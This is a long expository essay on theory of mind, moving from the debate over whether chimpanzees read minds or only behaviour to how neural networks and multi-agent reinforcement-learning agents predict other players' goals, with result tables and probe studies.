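In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (2008), Call and Tomasello reviewed the evidence and accepted that a behavioural rule can explain almost any single experiment, but replied that each experiment needs a different rule. They listed ten kinds of study on goals and sixteen on perception and knowledge. In one, chimpanzees stealing food from a person reached through an opaque tunnel more often than a clear one. In another, where the person had lowered her head and could only listen, they chose a silent door over a noisy one. In a third, human-raised chimpanzees saw someone turn on a light with a foot. They often copied this if the person's hands had been free, but mostly used their own hands if the person's hands had been full.

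Andrew Whiten had earlier described an *intervening variable* that could unite such results. Heyes explains the idea with thirst. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving saline injections each make a rat press a lever for water, drink more and tolerate bitter quinine. Linking each cause directly to each effect takes nine links, while linking every cause and effect to a single variable for thirst takes six. With ten causes and ten effects, the numbers are 100 and 20. Similarly, an animal could have one variable for "she knows where the food is", which many cues set and many decisions use. If the animal learned a new cue for that variable, the cue should affect all of those decisions at once.

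Heyes objects that separate links can produce the same transfer. A new cue may resemble an old one, or the animal may have met the two together, so that either brings the other to mind and it learns about both at once, as experiments on rats suggest. Robert Lurz offers an alternative explanation, a single variable that stands for something observable. Closed eyes, turned heads and opaque barriers all interrupt a direct line of gaze, so a chimpanzee could group them without any idea of seeing. Line of gaze doesn't cover the noisy door, but Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, suggests that "detection" would. Litmus paper detects acid without having a mind, and a chimpanzee could learn that it loses food whenever a competitor detects it, by eye or by ear.

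The variety of the results is good evidence against a separate rule for each experiment, but much weaker evidence about what the shared variable represents. Penn and Povinelli set a low standard in 2007. Halina reports that they agreed an animal has a mindreading variable if the variable changes reliably with another's mental state and the animal can use it to infer changes in that state. They also accepted that grouping outwardly different behaviour by its shared mental cause would count. ToMnet's embedding of an agent's favourite object probably meets that standard. The conditions for a goal variable are stricter, since the internal state must also combine with new layouts.

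Call and Tomasello thought in 2008 that chimpanzees understand goals and perceptions but not false beliefs. In the 2001 competition experiment, subordinate chimpanzees had treated a dominant with outdated information the same as one with no information. In a later study, described by Bugnyar (2017) in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, great apes passed a false-belief test that measures where they look in anticipation. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reports success with a different method. As with the Sally-Anne test, though, apes could also pass these tests by using a rule about where others last saw things.

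### Which hypothesis posits less

Both sides say their explanation is simpler, because they count different things. Povinelli and Vonk count kinds of variable, and a mindreader needs every category of behaviour that a behaviour reader needs, plus mental states. Their opponents count rules, and one mental state replaces many rules. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, adds that "parsimony" also covers how hard a task is for the animal and how well a hypothesis fits earlier theories, and that these considerations can conflict.

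Andrews describes an experiment proposed by the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which the same chimpanzees would face the tunnels and the doors in quick succession. If one variable drives both choices, a good choice in one task should make a good choice in the other more likely, even after researchers control for the stimuli. Suppose chimpanzees choose the opaque tunnel in 80 per cent of trials and the silent door in 80 per cent. Independent rules would produce both choices in 64 per cent of paired trials, and a shared variable could raise this to as much as 80 per cent. Andrews replies that a variable for detection would produce the same correlation. So would alertness, if chimpanzees choose better in both tasks when they are paying attention.

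### Severe tests

Halina argues that the logical problem would undermine any science that refers to things it can't observe. Carl Hempel pointed out in 1958 that if a theoretical term connects one observation with another, a law could connect them directly. Mindreaders always rely on observable cues, so an explanation based on a rule that starts from those cues is always available. It would be odd to demand an experiment that excludes this explanation for chimpanzees when no experiment could exclude it for people.

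In a second paper, *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), Halina takes her account of good evidence from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. On this account, a result supports a hypothesis only if the test would probably have gone against the hypothesis had it been false. Suppose a runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that the runner lost less than five kilograms. They are consistent with a loss of less than half a kilogram but don't support that claim, because the scale would still have shown 50 if the runner had lost slightly more.

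Halina thinks that experiments on chimpanzees severely test the hypothesis that they read minds. The hypothesis predicts a difference between two conditions, and researchers accept a difference only if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. Behaviour reading fits whether the chimpanzees succeed or fail, because its defenders can choose the rule after seeing the results, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

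The 5 per cent, however, is the risk of a false positive when the experimenter's change makes no difference to the animals. Mindreading could also be false because the animals follow a rule about who was present, in which case they would pass the test almost every time. The food competition is no more severe a test against that rival than the scale is for half a kilogram. Halina answers that a rival needs independent evidence before anyone has to rule it out. This is a fair demand when the supply of possible rules is unlimited, but it has less force against a definite rule stated in advance, such as "the agent goes to whatever it reached last time", which predicts failure in particular tests.

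### What it takes to represent a mental state

Buckner traces the dispute to a disagreement about representation. We recognise cows by their looks, sounds and smell, so our use of the concept "cow" matches those cues more closely than it matches actual cows. A horse in a cow costume, with recorded moos and some manure, would fool us. Yet we don't conclude that people can think only about those cues. Sceptics who hold that a chimpanzee represents only line of gaze need to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people's thoughts about cows.

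Buckner adapts his own criterion from Fred Dretske. An animal's internal state represents seeing if the animal keeps learning to revise which cues trigger that state, and the revisions make the state match more accurately what others see. A chimpanzee might learn to take account of the lighting, for example, or to ignore the gaze of a blind rival. Buckner adds that line of gaze is useful to chimpanzees only as a sign of seeing, because a dominant chimpanzee attacks over food that it sees.

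This makes the question easier to investigate, since researchers can test what an animal learns next. But a sceptic could say that the chimpanzee adopts any cue that predicts an attack, whether or not the cue has anything to do with seeing. Buckner concedes that the present evidence isn't conclusive.

### Blindfolds, buckets and barriers

Povinelli and Vonk believe that one kind of experiment, adapted from a proposal Heyes made in 1998, could avoid the logical problem. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over its head and finds itself in darkness, then puts on a blue one and can still see. It next meets two people wearing these buckets and can beg from either. The colours must be arbitrary, and the chimpanzee must never have watched anyone else wear the buckets, so that it can't have learned a direct link between a bucket's colour and the wearer's actions.

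*A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* summarises a version that Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks ran with infants. At 12 months, infants usually turn to look where an adult turns, even if the adult is wearing a blindfold. After wearing an opaque blindfold themselves, most infants stopped turning when the adult was blindfolded. Infants who had worn no blindfold, or one with a window in it, still turned, so familiarity with blindfolds alone doesn't explain the change.

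Results with animals are mixed. Heyes cites a 2011 pilot study in which Vonk and Povinelli found no sign of the ability in chimpanzees, but they tested only two or three animals, with 16 to 24 trials each. Andrews reports that chimpanzees passed a version of the test in 2015 and ravens in 2016. A more recent study, *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, reports that dogs do not infer what others can see from such experience.

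Behaviour reading could still explain success, as Andrews had argued in 2005 in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*. A chimpanzee in the dark bucket may learn that it can't do things with that bucket on, and so beg from the person who can. Generalising from oneself doesn't require a concept of mind, since someone who falls ill after eating a berry can predict that it will make others ill too. Penn and Povinelli replied that bumping into things isn't enough to make a chimpanzee expect no response to begging, and that it must also grasp that the wearer can't tell what is going on.

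Andrews's rule also fits the infants poorly, because the adult only had to turn towards an object, not do anything with it. But an infant that had worn the blindfold could have learned that turning its head with it on reveals nothing interesting. It is hard to say whether learning this already involves a thought about seeing.

Lurz and the psychologist Josef Perner suggest that the animal might instead learn which barriers are transparent and apply a rule about transparent barriers. Heyes finds this conceivable but points out that nobody has shown that animals think about transparency without thinking about seeing.

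Lurz proposed a harder test, in which a chimpanzee has to predict a rival's mistake. Real bananas are yellow, fake ones are orange, and a red screen makes yellow things look orange. A subordinate chimpanzee that understands this should take a real banana from behind the red screen, expecting its dominant rival to think the banana is fake. Buckner offers a behavioural explanation even for this choice. The subordinate may have learned from its own experience that a yellow thing behind a red screen prompts the same actions as an orange thing in the open.

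Andrews argues against relying on prediction alone to test for theory of mind. She says people often predict others' behaviour from habits, stereotypes or the situation, and turn to beliefs and desires mainly to explain behaviour that surprises them. In her proposed experiment, a chimpanzee learns that it can see through a certain bucket. The experimenter secretly swaps the bucket for an opaque one that looks the same, and another chimpanzee puts it on and behaves strangely. If the first chimpanzee then inspects the bucket, it may be wondering whether the other could see. Andrews admits that it may only be looking for a physical fault, so inspection would add to the evidence but would not be conclusive.

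### Submentalising

Heyes thinks both sides consider too narrow a range of alternatives. They invent rules from common sense and overlook what experiments have shown about attention, memory and perception. She calls such general processes "submentalising" when they produce behaviour that resembles mindreading. In one experiment, adults counted all the dots in a picture of a room. They were slower and less accurate when a human figure in the room faced only some of the dots, as if they couldn't help registering its view. An arrow in place of the figure had an equally strong effect, so the figure may just have directed their attention to one side.

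Heyes makes a similar suggestion about a raven experiment that she otherwise admires. A person buried cheese in two places, with a different competitor visible each time. When a raven later faced one of these competitors, it tended to go first to the cheese that this competitor had seen buried. It did not do so when a curtain had blocked the competitor's view of the burial, even though the raven could still see the competitor through a window in the curtain. Heyes thinks the sight of a competitor may simply have reminded the raven of a burial place, and done so less effectively when the curtain had changed how the competitor looked. She proposes keeping the curtain but burying the cheese where the competitor can see it through the window. A raven that considers what the competitor could see should then choose as it did without the curtain, while one that relies on such reminders should not.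 Halina objects that Heyes cites no evidence that a curtain disrupts ravens' memory in this way.

The association with distance that ToMnet seems to have learned may be a network's equivalent.

### From animals to networks

The logical problem applies in full to an observer network's outputs, but how much researchers can find out about the rival explanation differs from the animal and infant cases.

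Nobody knows everything a chimpanzee has watched other chimpanzees do, or which responses it inherited. When researchers train a network from scratch on a gridworld, they have every episode it learned from. They can check whether a proposed rule fits those episodes and work out what it predicts in a transfer test before they run the test. This answers Halina's complaint about rules that are proposed only after the results are known. They can also keep a cue out of training, which is harder with a large language model because its training text contains many descriptions of people acting on their beliefs.

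Researchers can also prevent a network from learning during the test. In a 1990 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, which Heyes discusses, two chimpanzees learned to take advice about hidden food from a person who had been in the room when it was hidden, rather than from one who had not. The experimenters then kept both advisers in the room and put a bag over one's head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees preferred the adviser who could see, but they chose at chance in the first five, so they may have learned a new rule during the test. Researchers can rule this out in a network by fixing its weights and resetting its memory between trials. They can also train identical copies of a network on histories that differ in a single respect, which is impossible with chimpanzees because no two start out the same.

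The blindfold experiment is harder to adapt to observer networks, because they never act and so have no experience of their own to apply to others. It suits game-playing agents and robots better. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes humanoid robots that learn which of two identical-looking blindfolds they can see through by wearing them. The model does this learning in a component named after a brain region, so success would show that the design works, but not that a network comes to apply its own experience to others through learning to predict. Some people also take our shared ancestry with chimpanzees as a reason to think that chimpanzees predict others as we do, but networks have no such ancestry.

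The greatest difference between networks and animals or infants is that researchers have more access to a network's internal states. If changing the state thought to represent a goal changes the network's prediction to match the new goal, the network isn't relying only on a direct link from observation to prediction that bypasses that state.

Even then, it can be unclear what the state represents. Suppose that changing it makes the network predict a path to the green object instead of the pink one. The state might stand for what the agent wants, what it last took or where its walks usually end, much as a chimpanzee's variable might stand for seeing or for line of gaze. Layouts that force the agent to take its second choice can distinguish some of these possibilities. But if two descriptions agree in every situation the network could encounter, examining its activations won't support one over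 the other, and the choice between them depends on a theory of representation such as Buckner's.

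## Playing agents compared: predicting moves against inferring goals

An observer network is trained only to predict accurately. A playing agent gets its reward from a game, so a prediction about another player helps only if it leads to a better move. Researchers have built different models of the other player into otherwise similar agents and compared the agents' rewards.

An agent doesn't need a model of an opponent that always follows the same policy. It can treat the opponent as part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning will find a good response. A model becomes useful when the agent meets several kinds of player that call for different responses, or a player who changes strategy.

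### An opponent encoder and a mixture of experts

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started from a deep Q-network. For each action a in a state s, such a network estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that will follow. When there is an opponent, this value is an average over what the opponent might do:

Q(s, a) = Σ_o P(o | s) × Q(s, a, o)

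where o is the opponent's action. An ordinary Q-network averages over all the opponents it has met, so its estimates may suit none of them well. He and colleagues added a second network that encodes how the current opponent has behaved so far, and tried two ways of using the encoding. The simpler design joins it to the encoding of the state and computes the action values from both. The other design, a *mixture of experts*, has several small networks that each estimate action values from the state alone. The opponent encoding only sets their weights:

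Q(s, a) = Σ_i w_i × Q_i(s, a)

Suppose one expert assigns an attack a value of 0.8 and another assigns it 0.2. If the opponent's record gives the first expert a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, the attack's weighted value is 0.74. If the weights are reversed, it is 0.26.

The basic versions of both designs learn only from the game's rewards. Other versions have an additional output trained to predict the opponent's action or type.

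They tested the designs in two games. In simulated soccer on a 6 × 9 grid, the opponent chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. The agent received statistics about the opponent, such as how often it had approached or avoided the agent. In quiz bowl, players hear a question word by word and the first to buzz may answer, gaining 10 points if right and losing 5 if wrong. The opponents were recorded human players, and the agent received each one's error rate, average buzzing point and number of questions answered. The table gives average rewards.

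| Design | Soccer | Quiz bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-network | 0.616 | 0.95 |
| Joined encodings | 0.660 | 1.04 |
| Joined encodings, also predicting action | 0.672 | 1.34 |
| Joined encodings, also predicting type | 0.669 | 1.25 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.675 | 1.29 |
| Mixture of experts, also predicting action | 0.664 | 1.00 |
| Mixture of experts, also predicting type | 0.672 | 1.29 |

Learning to predict the opponent helped the simpler design, especially in quiz bowl, but it did not help the mixture of experts. He and colleagues suggest that the mixture already sorts opponents into its own groups, which may not match the labels.

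An agent has little reason to infer goals in either game. The soccer opponent has two modes, so a single bit describes it. In quiz bowl, all the opponents presumably want points but differ in how long they wait before buzzing. A goal variable would have the same value for everyone, whereas the agent can use an opponent's average buzzing point, a behavioural regularity, to judge how long it can safely wait. Against people who usually buzzed in the last quarter of a question, the ordinary network lost 1.01 points per question on average and the mixture of experts gained 0.56.

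### Inferring a goal with one's own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed games in which the other player's goal is hidden and affects what the agent should do. Their agent has one network, which takes the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and outputs a probability for each action. It revises the guess as follows:

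1. At the start of an episode, it gives every possible goal equal weight.
2. After the other player moves, it runs its own network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped.
3. It adjusts the guess, leaving the network's weights alone, so that the network gives the observed move a higher probability. It makes ten such adjustments per move.
4. It puts the most likely goal into its own policy and chooses its next action.

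This is a form of inverse planning that uses the agent's own policy as the planner, as in simulation theory in psychology. The method assumes that the other player acts as the agent would with the same goal. Because of the swap, it also assumes that the other player has already worked out the agent's goal.

Raileanu and colleagues compared this agent with four others: one with no model of the other player, two that learned to predict the other player's next action, and one that was told the other player's true goal. One of the action predictors, adapted from He and colleagues' design, used a separate network and passed that network's hidden state to the policy.

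In the cooperative *Coin game*, two players collect coins of three colours, and each player has a colour that the other can't see. Both receive

R = n₁² + n₂² − n₃²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of coins the pair collects in the players' own colours, and n₃ is the number in the remaining colour. A pair that collects 3, 3 and 1 earns 17, while a pair that collects 3, 1 and 3 earns 1. An agent therefore needs to find out its partner's colour. The goal-inferring agents collected significantly more coins of their partner's colour than of the penalised colour. The agents without a model and the action predictors collected as many of one as of the other, so they earned less, even though the action predictors were right about half the time with five actions to choose from.

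Accuracy in predicting a partner's moves may come from regularities such as moving towards a nearby coin. Knowing the partner's colour may improve the prediction of most moves only a little, but it can matter a great deal for reward because the colour determines whether picking up a particular coin gains or loses points.

In the competitive *Recipe game*, each player needs three items for its recipe, but the grid has only two of each kind and the recipes overlap, so only one player can finish. The goal-inferring agent won about 75 to 80 per cent of its games against the agent with no model and against both action predictors, which won 15 to 20 per cent. The action predictor with a separate network only tied with the agent that had no model. The agent that was told its opponent's true goal beat the goal-inferring agent by a wide margin, so better inference could still improve play considerably.

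In the cooperative *Door game*, one player must stand on a switch to keep a door open while the other walks through to its goal. The goal-inferring agent again did best among the agents not told the goal, but its lead over the action predictors was smaller. It had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to model its partner, and it usually took more steps to infer the goal than in the other games.

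Across the three games, it settled on the correct goal in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. In the Coin game, agents began to favour their partner's colour at about the point in training when this figure reached 75 per cent, which suggests that the inferred goal caused this shift.

These results are the clearest case of agents that infer goals outperforming agents that predict actions. But the goal-inferring agent had a built-in variable for its partner's goal, in the same format as its own, and received a list of possible goals. The action predictors had to discover that a hidden colour existed and then learn what to do about it. An ideal action predictor would also need the partner's colour, so their failure shows only that these networks did not learn to use it in the training they had. Action prediction could still lead to a goal variable. The comparison also left out simple behavioural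 rules such as "collect the colours your partner has collected", which might have done well in the Coin game.

### What partner embeddings hold

Other designs leave the network to work out what to store about a partner. LIAM, which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) introduced in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has an encoder that compresses the agent's own observations and actions so far into an embedding z. During training, a decoder uses z to reconstruct what the partner is seeing and doing. The loss at each step is

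(reconstructed observation − true observation)² − log P(partner's action | z)

The researchers discard the decoder after training, and the agent chooses its actions based on z and its current observation. The game's rewards don't affect the encoder, so z holds whatever helps reconstruction, whether or not it helps the agent earn rewards.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games, each with ten fixed partner or opponent policies. They compared it with a recurrent agent that had no explicit model of other players and with a classifier agent trained to identify which of the ten policies it was facing. LIAM earned more reward than the agent with no model. The classifier agent came close to LIAM only in the game where each player must reach the landmark of its own colour but only the other player can see that colour. The players must send each other messages, and the policies are easy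 to tell apart because they use different codes. In the foraging and pursuit games, the classifier agent could not tell the policies apart and earned less than LIAM.

In the message game, LIAM's embeddings clustered by partner policy, but each policy appeared in several clusters. Papoudakis and colleagues speculate that the clusters also reflect the current message and the agent's colour. After ten steps, the decoder could recover the agent's colour from the embedding with more than 90 per cent accuracy. In one episode, the agent first headed for the blue landmark, then turned to the correct red one after seeing how its partner reacted to further messages.

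The goal in this embedding is thus the agent's own, which it learned from its partner. The partner's colour was always visible, so the agent didn't have to infer it. Apart from the agent's goal, the embedding seems to hold a mixture of policy type and current circumstances. The comparison of rewards used the same ten policies as training, so it can't show whether the embedding would help with a partner that has a familiar goal but unfamiliar habits.

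In *Planning with Quantized Opponent Models* (2025), the agent learns a small set of explicit opponent policy types, updates the probability of each during play and uses those probabilities to plan.

### Unfamiliar partners

The cooking agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* also sorts partners into types, but it is tested with partners it has never played with. The researchers train a pool of partners, group them by how well they cook with one another, and train one response policy for each group. During play, one network predicts the new partner's intentions from its behaviour so far, and a separate network for each group predicts what a member of that group would intend. The agent uses the response policy for the group whose predictions are closest to those of the first network.

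In six of seven fully visible kitchens, and in all seven when visibility was limited, this agent did at least as well as a single policy trained with the whole pool of ten partners. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew as the pool grew from 5 partners to 75.

In a simple signalling game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. Every Alice wants Bob to guess correctly, but different Alices use different codes, and there are 24 ways to match the numbers with the letters. Bob therefore has to infer Alice's policy, not her goal. A single policy for Bob did about as well as selecting among specialist policies when there were few Alices in training, but did worse when there were many.

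The "intentions" in the cooking game also fall short of goals. The training label at each moment is the partner's next use of the button for handling objects, such as picking up an onion, so the networks predict an action several steps ahead. When the researchers replaced the list of 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, the average score fell only slightly. The partners did have different goals, because each had received random bonuses during training for events such as picking up a plate, but the agent had no component for inferring those bonuses.

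### Short and long horizons

Predicting an opponent's next action is most useful when only that action matters. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, contrast rock-paper-scissors, where a player only needs to predict the opponent's next move, with chess, where a player also has to consider later positions.

Over longer horizons, a destination can be much easier to predict than a route. In *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*, Yu, Jiang and Lu point out that an opponent can walk from (0, 0) to (2, 2) by six shortest routes. An observer certain of the destination may still be unable to predict the first step.

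A race on an 11 × 11 grid illustrates the benefit of representing an opponent's destination. The opponent heads for one of two reward cells, and whoever reaches a cell first gets its reward. One learner's table of values depended on the opponent's action, and another's depended on the opponent's destination. After 100,000 training steps, the learner that used destinations had useful values around both cells, while the other had them mostly around one. After 10 million steps, the two tables were nearly the same where it mattered. In this simple case, representing the destination made learning faster but didn't lead to a noticeably better final policy.

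Their full method is further from inferring goals than its name suggests. Looking back over an episode, it uses the agent's own value estimates to select one of the opponent's next few states as the "subgoal". This is a state the agent benefits from anticipating, whether or not the opponent was trying to reach it.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues train four encoders, which predict the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a future state and the agent's own future reward. A mixing network, trained together with the policy, sets the weight of each encoding, so the researchers don't have to choose one target in advance. The combination matched or beat earlier methods in games that included foraging, pursuit, poker and football. In some games, the encoding trained on the agent's own future reward was more useful than those trained on the opponent's actions or future states.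 That encoding can reflect that an opponent is about to lower the agent's score without representing the opponent's goal.

### Better rewards without the goal

An agent that scores higher after researchers add a goal-inference module may not be using the inferred goal. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) tests this in a game where two players compete for food on an 11 × 11 map and can see only part of it. A network takes the agent's recent observations and produces a heatmap of where the opponent is probably heading. The network learns from records of finished games, which show where the opponent next found food. The agent receives the heatmap as an extra layer on its map.

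After training, Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the heatmap and again measured the agent's advantage over an ordinary Q-network. The table gives the advantage in pieces of food per game against the opponent used in training. In thick fog, players see two cells in each direction, and in thin fog they see five. One-step learning, in which the agent updates its estimates from one reward at a time, often made the ordinary network's training unstable, and three-step learning was more reliable.

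| Map and learning method | Advantage with heatmap | Advantage with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse food, thick fog, three-step | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Sparse food, thin fog, three-step | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Sparse food, thin fog, one-step | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Dense food, thick fog, one-step | +0.57 | +0.53 |

On the sparse map with three-step learning, the advantage disappeared without the heatmap, so the agent was relying on it. On the dense map with one-step learning, the advantage hardly changed. The module had made training more stable, and the finished agent barely needed to know where the opponent was going. Anyone who looked only at the rewards would have seen similar advantages of 0.64 and 0.57 and might have explained them the same way. (Blanking a layer also gives the network an input unlike those it trained on, so some of the losses may come from that disruption. There were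 only three training runs per setting on the sparse map.)

When the ordinary network also trained well, inferring the opponent's destination helped most where food was sparse and visibility poor. On the dense map, losing a race for food mattered little because there was more nearby. On the sparse map under thin fog, giving both agents a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were cut the advantage from 0.96 to 0.04, but under thick fog an advantage of 0.60 remained. If the ordinary network had trained well, the module barely helped against an opponent that went for whatever food was nearest the agent, because that opponent's destination depended mainly on the agent's own position, which the agent already had.

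Even where the agent relied on the heatmap, the heatmap may not have reflected what the opponent wanted. The food and starting positions were the same in every game on a map, so the network could have memorised common routes. Raileanu and colleagues' Coin game is a better test in this respect because the coins move between episodes, so a memorised route would be of little use.

More generally, reward can't identify the internal variable because an agent can play well by distinguishing only the players who require different responses. It can treat two players with different goals alike if the same response works against both, but it must distinguish two players with the same goal if their habits require different responses, as in quiz bowl. Reward therefore favours sorting players by the best response to them, which the cooking agent does explicitly when it groups partners by how well they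 cook together. In some games this sorting coincides with the players' goals, so an agent that represents goals and one that represents only responses can earn the same reward.

### Adapting from the history of play

Some recent agents have no separate module for modeling the other player. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. A sequence model reads the match history and chooses the agent's next move.

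The agents played half their training matches against other learning agents and half against simple programs. Each program was defined by five probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents received no label for their opponent, but after training against the simple programs they could quickly work out a good response within a match.

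Predicting these agents' moves doesn't require a goal variable. The simple programs have no goals, and all that can be learned about one from its history is in its first move and eight counts of how often it cooperated and how often it defected after each of the four outcomes. The learning agents do pursue rewards, but every match has the same payoffs, so their goals don't differ. Weis and colleagues didn't examine the networks' internal states, and their results are compatible with a model that stores something like these counts.

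Adapting to an opponent also made the agents exploitable. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorters then trained against each other, they pushed each other into cooperating more.

With the full mixture of opponents, the agents ended up cooperating. But when Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each match which program or kind of agent they faced, they ended up defecting, which left both players worse off. The researchers' explanation is that these agents no longer needed to learn to adapt during a match, so there was no adaptation for the other player to shape.

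### Representing a reward and valuing it

Cooperation in these experiments doesn't show that an agent cares about the other player's reward. The difference is easiest to see if we write what an agent maximises as

U = R_self + w × R_other

An agent with a positive w values the other player's reward, one with a negative w wants the other player to do badly, and one with w = 0 is indifferent. All three agents may need an accurate estimate of R_other, and the estimate doesn't determine w. Even the indifferent agent needs it if the other player's choices affect its own reward.

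Raileanu and colleagues' agents use the same procedure to infer the other player's goal in all three games, but how they use the inferred goal depends on the rewards in each game. In the Coin game, an agent cooperates by collecting its partner's colour, because those coins raise its own reward. In the Recipe game, an agent can use the inferred goal to obstruct its opponent. Suppose it needs one sun and has inferred that its opponent needs two. Because the grid contains only two suns, the agent can ruin its opponent's recipe by taking one early.

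In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) used one method of goal inference for both helping people and catching them. Their robot starts with a list of goals a person might have and several ways of pursuing each, and updates the probability of each goal after every move. It also tries to steer the person towards states where different goals call for different actions. For example, a person's next step can reveal much more about their goal at a fork, where people with different goals usually turn different ways, than in a corridor where everyone walks forward.

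In a cooking task, the robot used this method to work out which meal the person was making and help with it. In hide-and-seek, it worked out where the person was going and caught them sooner. In both tasks, the method inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did.

To test whether an agent values another player's reward, one could change the game so that helping benefits only the other player. In the Coin game, the partner's coins would then count only towards the partner's score. An agent with a large enough positive w would keep collecting them, while one with w = 0 would have no reason to once it had learned the new payoffs, even if it still inferred its partner's colour correctly.

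## What has been decoded from the internal states of playing agents

An agent's rewards can't show what it has stored about the other players, so some researchers have trained probes on the activations of trained agents. The most informative cases are agents trained only on a game's rewards, and not to predict other players. If a probe can decode information about a partner from such an agent's activations, the agent either developed that information by learning to play or simply received it in its observations.

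### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this kind in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* Three agents move around a plane with three landmarks. At every step they lose reward for collisions and for the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, so they do best when each covers a different landmark. Each agent's network receives 14 numbers: the agent's position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

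The researchers trained the agents for 100,000 episodes, then froze them and recorded 4,000 more episodes of 25 steps each. For each step, they trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, with higher accuracy later in the episode. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate, and predictions from the agent's chosen action were no better than guessing. An extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports 55 to 80 per cent accuracy from the first hidden layer and close to chance from the raw observations.

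It may seem odd that the hidden layer beats the observations, since the network computes the layer from them and can't add information. But a linear probe can only add up weighted inputs. A partner at position p is nearer to landmark a than to landmark b exactly when

(b − a) · (a + b − 2p) > 0

which requires multiplying coordinates together. If every coordinate changes sign, the nearest landmark stays the same but a weighted sum of the coordinates reverses, so a linear probe gets little from raw positions. A hidden layer can work out such comparisons and leave the result where a linear probe can find it. Even an untrained layer of 128 units would probably do some of this, and Matiisen and colleagues report no probe of an untrained network.

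### Favourite landmarks

The 50 to 70 per cent figure comes from agents trained with a precaution. Without it, under the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark. The table shows one training run. The rows for trained partners give the percentage of successful episodes in which each agent ended on each landmark. The agents covered all three landmarks in 48 per cent of episodes. The rows for fixed partners give success rates in a separate test, in which only the named landmark was free.

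| Agent and partners | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, trained partners | 74 | 25 | 1 |
| Agent 2, trained partners | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Agent 3, trained partners | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Agent 1, fixed partners | 65 | 42 | 3 |
| Agent 2, fixed partners | 28 | 75 | 2 |
| Agent 3, fixed partners | 5 | 2 | 78 |

A probe could have been right about agent 3 in 99 per cent of these episodes by always answering "landmark 3". Agent 3's destination had only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, against 1.58 bits for an even choice among three landmarks, so there was almost nothing to decode. Constant guesses for all three agents would have averaged 83 per cent, which is more than the probe achieved once this shortcut was gone. Matiisen and colleagues therefore trained new agents and shuffled their order in every episode. Because the order determines which inputs describe which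 partner, an agent could no longer rely on a particular partner's habit.

For the fixed-partner test, the researchers paired one trained agent with two programs that each always go straight to their own fixed landmark. Although such partners are about as easy to predict as possible, agent 3 almost always failed unless the landmark they left free was its favourite.

These agents had divided up the landmarks by habit, so none of them needed to work out where the others were going. An agent that ignores its partners ends on at most one landmark per episode, so its success rates for the three possible free landmarks can't add up to more than 100 per cent, or 33 per cent on average. The nine fixed-partner figures in the table average 33 per cent, and the journal version gives an average of 31 per cent over five training runs. Agent 1 shows a trace of adaptation, since its three rates add up to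 110 per cent. The shuffled agents averaged 40 per cent, so they took some account of their partners, though not much considering that these partners never fail.

### What the final landmark records

The landmark where a partner ends up is a future outcome, which an agent may be able to predict from the partner's present position alone. The probe did better than chance even at the first step, possibly, as the journal version suggests, because the network treats the closest landmark as each agent's destination. The network also has no memory and doesn't receive its partners' velocities, so with the order shuffled, two partners standing in the same spot produce the same activations, whatever each has done before. The probe therefore can't be reading a goal that the agent inferred from its partner's past choices.

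The outcome also depends on the agent being probed. When the three agents cover different landmarks, an agent heading for landmark 1 rules that landmark out for the others. A probe that could read only the agent's own destination would then be right about a partner half the time, by elimination. Matiisen and colleagues found that an agent's own destination was generally easier to read than its partners', so 50 per cent is a fairer baseline than 33. Accuracies of 70 or 80 per cent are still well above that baseline, but those at the lower end of the range are not.

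Accuracy stayed below 100 per cent even at the last step, when the answer is almost obvious from the positions. According to the journal version, this is because an agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, not which partner is going to which of the other landmarks. This fits the way reward generally favours distinctions that change the agent's best response.

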